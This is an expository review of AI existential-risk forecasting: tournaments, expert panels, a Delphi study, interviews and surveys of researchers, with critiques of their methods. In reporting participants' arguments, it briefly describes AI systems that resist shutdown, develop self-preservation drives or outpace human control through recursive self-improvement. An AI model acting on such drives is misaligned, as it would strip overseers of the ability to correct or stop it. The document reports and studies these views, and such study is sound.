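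Forecasts about extinction are hard to score. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Philip Tetlock (2022) argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Tetlock pioneered the study of superforecasters, but nobody knows whether their skill at short-range questions extends to the year 2100.

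### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to the end of October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people who had studied existential risk, formally or informally, and could spare at least three hours a week for three to four months. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on effort and accuracy, and a training course that had improved people's forecasts in a randomised trial.

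These terms attracted an unusual group of experts. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many experts also found the work too much, and 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A commenter on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suggested that spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is an odder choice for a scientist than for a hobbyist forecaster. The experts who signed up may therefore have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, such as the idea that AI could kill everyone.

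In the four-stage tournament, participants first made forecasts alone, then joined teams where they compared and debated them. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

The organisers could not wait until 2050 or 2100 to pay participants, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions about those years. Each participant gave their own forecast and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Those whose predictions of the two groups' answers came closest scored highest. For example, a participant who put extinction at 5% but correctly predicted a median of 1% among superforecasters would score well, whatever happens in 2100. The method rewards people for understanding how others think, in the hope that such people also have good judgment in general.

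### What the two groups predicted

The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these medians for events caused by AI. The expert medians cover only the 30 experts who specialised in AI.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
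|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability about eight times as high as the superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030, the experts' probability was 200 times as high, but both groups thought it very unlikely.

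The tournament experts' 3% is close to the 5% that conference authors gave in 2023, though the conference authors were also counting permanent disempowerment. One would expect people recruited for their interest in existential risk to give a similar number to a narrower event.

The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6% among experts from all fields and 1% among superforecasters. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but only one-fifth as likely to cause human extinction. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors in remote places, whereas a hostile AI system might search for them.

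Superforecasters gave low estimates of AI risk but still thought it deserved resources. In surveys before and after the tournament, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers among efforts to reduce existential risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. The organisers also asked how participants would divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on these risks. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first on this question, but only in the later survey. They may have thought that AI risk was smaller than nuclear risk but more neglected.

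Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers, a measure called reciprocal scoring, gave lower probabilities. The median for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who numbered only five. The lower estimates may be sounder, but superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community whose members have talked to one another for years, so their advantage may reflect familiarity with each other's views rather than better judgment about AI.

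### Four months of argument

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side in the persuasion tournament materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, even though participants could earn money for persuasive arguments.

Forecasters who gave low estimates wrote that an AI system would face enormous practical problems in killing everyone, that millions of people live in very remote places, and that humans would defend themselves. Forecasters who gave high estimates pointed to engineered diseases, attacks on supply chains and systems that might resist being shut down, and noted that an attack might need to succeed only once. Teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time to matter.

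Karger and colleagues find the stalemate puzzling if participants were carefully weighing evidence and updating their beliefs. It makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions about the distant future, where they would never be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI partly fit this description. Their long-range forecasts were extreme but their short-range ones were not, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

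The format may also partly explain the failure to converge. Former participants described teams of a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames, who wrote hasty notes and sometimes took more than a week to reply. One participant had forgotten the original reasoning by the time a reply came. Another wanted to set up calls but had only comment threads. The failure to converge is good evidence that written exchanges among busy strangers do not settle this question, but weaker evidence that no other format could. The institute later tried a closer collaboration among 22 people, in which the concerned participants put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

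### The tournament's first results

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both groups had badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. Four of the questions were about how soon AI systems would reach certain scores on standard tests or win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

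| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

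Experts assigned the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, but still gave each one less than a 50% chance.

Over all 38 questions, though, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance. Overall accuracy was similar partly because experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on green technology. Experts expected the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram by 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected far more carbon capture than there was, and experts overestimated it by more.

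The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change, or another of predicting that current trends would continue. This is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems, because many questions were about rare events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, probably enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

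The most important result for existential risk is that participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions had little connection with their long-term risk estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their forecasts for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, and better forecasters were neither more nor less worried about AI. This also weakens the case for trusting the low estimates of people who scored well at predicting others' forecasts, because that case rested partly on the finding that these reciprocal scores correlated with short-range accuracy.

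### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Participants in a tournament that ends after a few months cannot revise their forecasts as the technology improves. In June 2025 the institute started LEAP, a standing panel that it surveys roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel's aim as tracking what computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public believe about AI's future, and why. Participants explain their forecasts in writing, and most of the questions have answers that can eventually be checked.

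The panel began with 339 experts, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Only 20 of the industry group worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. More than half of the experts were economists or policy specialists, so the panel's medians do not represent the views of AI researchers specifically. The mix of experts seems to have mattered little for forecasts of AI progress. In the first three rounds, only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. The groups may not agree as closely about catastrophe.

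Because the same people answer each time, a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change of mind. In April and May 2026 the organisers repeated a first-round question about how important AI will be by 2040. Participants answered on a ten-point scale invented by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between the groups. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15% of participants raising theirs by more than a point and 11% lowering theirs by more than a point.

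The same round produced a headline date of 2050 for AGI, defined as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. That date came from a question that told experts to assume most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. In a separate question, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen. Multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.80 × 0.50), and by the same rough calculation the chance does not reach 50% until the later 2050s.

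### Forecasts of harm and benefit in 2026

The panel answered questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026 and about AI's benefits in the next round. In both rounds, participants gave separate answers for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Even in the slow scenario, household robots can make coffee and load the dishwasher in some homes.

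| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

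The forecasts of harm in the table come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, so AI accounts for most of that risk. Participants on both sides thought faster progress was more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into acting.

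These experts were less worried than the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, even though AI improved greatly between 2022 and 2026. The tournament's AI experts put the chance of the same kind of catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, without assuming rapid progress. The most likely reason for the difference is that the tournament attracted specialists who had already studied existential risk, while the standing panel includes many economists and policy researchers who have not.

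The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. This reverses the usual order, in which superforecasters are the least worried and the public expects more harm than experts do. Participants were most often thinking of errors in power grids and other critical systems, or cyberattacks. Experts also gave roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of the world's eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040.

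The forecasts of benefits come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the June and July 2026 round. Experts expect deaths from the three diseases in the table to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 even if AI progress is slow, and by about 80% if it is rapid. Many participants doubted that new drugs would be the main reason. They thought people die of these diseases mainly because of poverty and weak health systems, which AI might or might not improve.

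If progress is rapid, experts expect rich countries' economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% in the past two decades. They expect a much smaller boost for developing countries, where some fear that automation will eliminate the kind of factory jobs that helped other countries grow rich. They expect average life satisfaction, which was 5.44 out of 10 worldwide in 2025, to hardly change in any of the scenarios. Participants pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed it much.

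All these figures are conditional on how fast AI progresses, so it would be useful to know how likely the experts think each speed is. The panel's first report appeared to include those probabilities.

### The "23%" error

The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best description of AI progress. In that report, the institute described this as a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely resemble that scenario, but the organisers had not asked for that probability.

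A predicted vote share can be far from a probability. If a pollster predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning might be 90%. The gap could be just as large on this question. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it does not. The expert's best forecast of the vote share for "rapid" is then 35% (0.23 × 0.85 + 0.77 × 0.20). Under the same assumptions, an expert who honestly forecasts a 23% vote share believes that rapid progress has only about a 5% chance.

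Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and titotal described its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute then corrected the wording in its report, but some of the answers behind the 23% are probably vote shares and others probabilities, so nobody can say with confidence how likely the experts thought rapid progress was. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

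Ezra Karger, who helps to run the panel, defended asking about the vote because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. The organisers can score a prediction about a vote, but not one about "rapid progress". Karger also objected that the mistake affected one question in a long report whose main findings had other support. Both points are fair, but titotal rightly replied that the panel could also ask for the plain probability and use the vote only for scoring. Journalists were also more likely to pick out this question than any other, because it came closest to asking whether AI will transform the world by 2030.

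The 2026 question on AGI was better designed in this respect. It also relied on the panel's future judgment, but it asked for the probability that more than half of the members would agree, so the answers were probabilities.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

A Delphi study is another way to let experts learn from each other. Participants answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. Anonymity is meant to stop people from deferring to the most senior participants. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the experts came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers.

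The experts considered 24 risks, including discrimination, loss of privacy and cyberattacks. For each, they spread their probability over five levels of harm in the next five years, assuming that governments and companies take no new measures against it. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic". They rated AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, as the most severe risk, with a 21.5% chance of reaching that level. When they assumed sensible precautions instead, they still gave five of the risks more than a 10% chance and all 24 more than 5%.

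These numbers look far more alarming than those from the standing panel, whose median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even with rapid progress. Most of the difference comes from how "catastrophic" is defined. Saeri and colleagues applied it to more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisational-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. The panel's threshold was 10% of humanity, or about 800 times as many deaths. The financial threshold is also lower than it looks. If AI progress is rapid, the panel's experts saw a one-in-four chance that cybercrime losses reported to the FBI alone will reach $93 billion in 2031.

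An expert could therefore, without contradiction, give a catastrophe a 20% chance in the Delphi study and give extinction almost no chance. Also, the study reports mean percentages, while the panel reports medians.

The 24 risks overlap heavily, so it would be wrong to add them together. An AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", and Saeri and colleagues also list competition between developers, which is more a cause of other disasters than a disaster in itself. If the risks were independent, and 18 of them had a 10% chance and the rest 5%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 89%. The study's estimates don't establish where the overall probability lies between 21.5% and near certainty.

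Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of beliefs and warn that small changes to the thresholds could move a risk across the 10% line. The study was designed to rank the risks against each other, and it is most useful for that. They are less careful in the introduction, where they write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI roughly a 3% chance. That was the median for AI experts, while the median for superforecasters was 0.38%.

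### Mathematics, benchmarks and revenue

Forecasts of AI's abilities are easier to test, and the clearest recent test comes from mathematics. In the 2023 survey of conference authors, the pooled forecast was a 50% chance that within 27 years, or by about 2050, AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. One of these, the Riemann hypothesis, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. It was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey.

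The authors' 50% date of 2050 left some room for an earlier success. If the chance was the same every year, their forecast implied about a 7% chance within three years. For LEAP's *Wave 2*, 277 experts on the standing panel estimated in August and September 2025 how likely AI was to solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve it. Their median was 60% by 2040, which also implies about a 7% chance by November 2026 under the same assumption. The result would therefore have surprised these experts about as much, even though they had two more years of evidence and an easier target.

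The median forecast of 60% looks better or worse depending on the scoring rule. One common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. The median expert would get 0.16, which is respectable. The expert at the 75th percentile, who said 81%, would get 0.04, and the one at the 25th percentile, who said 30%, would get 0.49. But timing doesn't affect the score, so an expert who expected a proof next year could have given the same answer as one who expected it in 2039.

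In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, and the leaders of AI companies were the most accurate, though slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd was more optimistic about progress than most people, but he predicted a top score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models had reached 94% by September.

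The order of the groups matches the tournament's results on AI, where experts also beat superforecasters. This ranking may not be permanent, because superforecasters have since changed their minds. In spring 2026 they expected AGI slightly earlier than the standing panel's experts did. However, AI progress is still overtaking all the groups' forecasts. In the same round, experts predicted how long a software task the best AI model could complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model at 3.1 hours.

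One group's predictions for the end of 2025 were fairly accurate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed these predictions, which came from 421 people mostly recruited through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from it above 10%.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
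| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on mathematics and too hopeful about software, but expected only about half of the actual revenue. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from "medium" to "high", its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. But they expected public concern about technology to grow much more than it has.

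The evidence doesn't show that worried people understand AI best, or that their fears deserve more weight. These forecasts looked only one year ahead, while the tournament's looked two or three, so the comparison favors the one-year forecasts. Within the group, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

### Faster progress and the size of the risk

The Riemann proof and the benchmark scores are evidence about how soon very powerful AI will exist. They are at most indirect evidence about how likely such AI is to cause a catastrophe. So even if forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve, they did not necessarily underestimate its dangers.

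After the tournament, its organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. Someone who shared the superforecasters' views in 2022 and has since become sure that AGI is coming should therefore put the risk about four times higher, which is still below the AI experts' original 2%.

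The fourfold rise may overstate the effect of assuming AGI. The first question was about extinction caused by AI, but the second, as Hadshar quotes it, was about human extinction with no cause specified. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause was already 1%. If they took the second question literally, assuming AGI might have made little difference to their answers.

How much a person should revise a low estimate depends on why it was low. Some participants in the tournament doubted that ever larger models would keep improving, and later events have weakened that argument. Others thought that killing everyone would be too hard, or that people would never put AI in charge of critical systems. The ability to prove theorems is no evidence about how many people live beyond an AI's reach. It may be some evidence that AI could invent new weapons, or new defences against them,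 and people will disagree about which matters more.

The most and least worried participants had also agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-range indicators, so both groups will tend to be right or wrong together when these resolve. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The standing panel's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage is closer to the main dispute, because the answer depends on AI's effects in the world as well as its capabilities.

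## Interviews and structured debates on why researchers disagree

In the 2022 tournament, the better short-range forecasters were about as worried about AI as the rest, so forecasting skill doesn't explain why people disagree about the danger. Several research teams have looked for other explanations by interviewing AI researchers, testing what they know about AI safety, and paying people with opposite views to argue for weeks.

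### Twenty-five interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at a frontier AI company, four had left one, and nine were in universities. The remaining five worked at other technology companies or at nonprofits.

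The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25. It found seven of the interviewees by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on subjects such as self-improving models. The other ten came from professional contacts and from earlier interviewees, whom the team asked to suggest people who might disagree with them.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions. Interviewees described how they expected AI to speed up AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and how the risks of this speedup compared with other risks from AI. They also said whether they expected an intelligence explosion, meaning recursive self-improvement that keeps speeding up until it no longer needs people.

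Twenty of the 25 interviewees identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it. Six interviewees feared that the first company or government to automate AI research would gain a lead that nobody else could close.

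But 16 of the 25 also voiced technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 both doubted it and ranked automated research among the worst risks. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

Much of the disagreement was about research ideas. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between thinking of a good experiment and carrying it out, and often expected the thinking to be harder for AI. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical. Even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick the valuable ideas in advance. A professor, by contrast, described AI research as an enormous search through design choices and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

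Most of the researchers at frontier companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on the interviews, Field (2026) counts 12 of the 21 people with a clear view as expecting current trends to continue until AI can match human AI researchers.

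### What a sample of 25 can show

The 25 participants, 20 of whom (80%) held this view, were not a representative sample of AI researchers. The team looked for people who had written about self-improving AI or attended workshops on related subjects, and people who dismiss the idea have little reason to spend an hour discussing it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which did not select people for their interest in the subject, only 29% of respondents thought a similar argument about runaway progress was probably right.

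The counts also depend on how the team classified the answers. Severin Field, who conducted the study, read the transcripts and devised the categories alone, so there is no second reader's classification for comparison. For the charts, Anthropic's model Claude processed each anonymised transcript separately and assigned the interviewee to a category or to "unsure".

One result shows how imprecise this can be. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly keep their most capable research systems for internal use. The detailed results cover only the 20 participants with a clear answer, of whom ten expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. Even if all six mixed answers counted as "internal", the total would be 16, not 17.

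Low counts are even harder to interpret, because interviewees may not mention a subject they weren't asked about. Six people raised the concentration of power, but others may have worried about it too.

The interviews are better evidence about the range of opinion, because a single case can disprove a claim about everyone in a group. One researcher at a frontier company rejected the "all or nothing view" of self-improving AI and expected gradual change, so researchers at these companies do not all hold that view. Academics do not all doubt self-improving AI either, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work.

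### Access, employer interest and self-selection

Interviewees offered three explanations for the split between companies and universities. Company staff see new systems early, their employers benefit from high expectations, and people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies.

Early access to unreleased systems probably contributes to the disagreement. One interviewee attributed the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone" inside the companies, where staff had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. But the evidence interviewees cited most often for rapid progress, METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete on its own, is public and available to professors too. The four former company researchers, who had presumably also seen unreleased systems, had mixed views about how clear the path was. Four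 people are too few to settle the question, but their views suggest that seeing such systems does not lead everyone to the same conclusion.

Sceptics tend to prefer employer interest as the explanation. Frontier companies need investors, and investors like to hear that a product will soon transform the world. The interviews were anonymous, which removed the incentive to generate publicity, but people can also come to sincerely believe what benefits their employer. If employer interest had badly distorted judgment at the companies, their forecasts should have been far too optimistic. Benjamin Todd found that company leaders' recent forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, and more accurate than anyone else's. His finding is about the speed of progress so far, so it doesn't show whether progress will become explosive.

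One academic said that people who raise recursive self-improvement at universities risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher suspected that academics feared losing funding. All the frontier company researchers, by contrast, said they regularly discussed the subject at work. A professor from China reported widespread scepticism in China too, and described Chinese AI companies as more interested in applications and revenue.

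Self-selection probably explains the largest part of the split. Researchers who expect AI to transform the world soon have a strong reason to join the companies building it, and those who don't can more comfortably stay in a university. Colleagues then reinforce the opinions that people arrived with. Early access may add to the gap, especially on timing. Separating these causes would require interviewing the same researchers before and after they changed jobs, which this study did not do.

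### Tools and agents

In 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed AI researchers, presenting standard arguments for existential risk and recording their reactions. These interviews supplied most of the statements in Field's 2025 survey. According to Field, Gates found that the researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing.

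Field e-mailed the 2025 survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. The list also included about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections and the members of an AI safety fellowship. Of the 111 people who took part, 87 reached the final third of the survey. The published breakdown by occupation is consistent with a total of 86 people, including 57 academics, 14 people working in industry and eight safety researchers.

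Respondents rated how far they agreed with nine statements, and Field found two clusters of opinion:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** Future AI systems will have no goals of their own, people can always turn them off, and warnings of catastrophe are generally overstated.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

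People who agreed with the "tool" statements tended to want AGI sooner. But Field clustered statements, not people, linking two statements if the correlation between their answers was at least 0.25. At a correlation of 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must have held a mixture of both views.

In the survey's most quoted result, about 78% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because a person can think that the press exaggerates a danger and still want researchers to work on it. The 78% figure also doesn't measure how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was.

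### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Field also asked how well respondents knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals. For example, a machine meant to fetch coffee and one meant to cure cancer would both fail if somebody switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent that.

The paper's summary mistakenly says that only 21% of experts had heard of the term. That figure is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. Another 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little about it. So at least 37% had heard of it.

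Respondents less familiar with the research were less concerned, and Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing it than from disagreeing with it. The data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

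The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Only 15% of those who knew the term well or fairly well thought that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. But the people who knew the term probably included most of the safety researchers, who strongly rejected that statement. If 25 respondents knew the term, and eight of them were safety researchers who all disagreed, the four or so who agreed would make up about 24% of the other 17. Having safety researchers in the sample would then explain about a third of the gap.

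Worrying about AI could also lead people to learn the vocabulary, since someone who starts to worry will probably read about the subject, while someone who finds the worry absurd won't bother. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About 51% of respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, though most knew little or nothing of the term "instrumental convergence".

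An experiment can separate these possibilities, and Field included a small one. Each respondent read one of four texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but the data were too weak to show that any text had an effect. With about 22 people per text and less than five minutes of reading, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect.

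### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

A longer explanation did change some people's minds at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

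Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the mean estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of these people, 54 gave the same answer twice, 29 raised their estimate, and six lowered it.

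| Knowledge of the subject before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most after the talk, as one would expect if not knowing the arguments keeps concern low. But before the talk, people who knew little gave about the same estimates as people who knew a lot. This may be a selection effect, since newcomers who thought AI risk was ridiculous probably didn't attend, and those who did were likely to be uneasy already.

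Before the event, 93% of these 89 audience members agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Only eight were academics or other faculty in any field, so the poll shows little about AI researchers' views.

The changes are also less precise than they look. People chose from seven bands, such as 40–60%, and the averages use the middle of each band, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points. Respondents had to assume that AI companies would face little outside interference, which probably raised all the estimates. There was no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to give a higher answer after the talk. Of the 129 people who answered beforehand, 40 gave no second answer that could be matched, and they may have been less impressed. The second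 poll came straight after the event, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and concerned forecasters

If sceptics disagreed only because they didn't know the arguments, enough time with well-informed opponents should change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this idea in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), followed by a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

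The organisers recruited 11 sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. They also recruited 11 people they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10%, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them.

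Participants read background material, debated on a private forum and held a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks. Each caller had to summarise the other's views, and a moderator usually kept the discussion on track. Sceptics could also question specialists from organisations such as Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

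| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned group, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, but the concerned group's was still more than 150 times as high as the sceptics'. The debate caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said it was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

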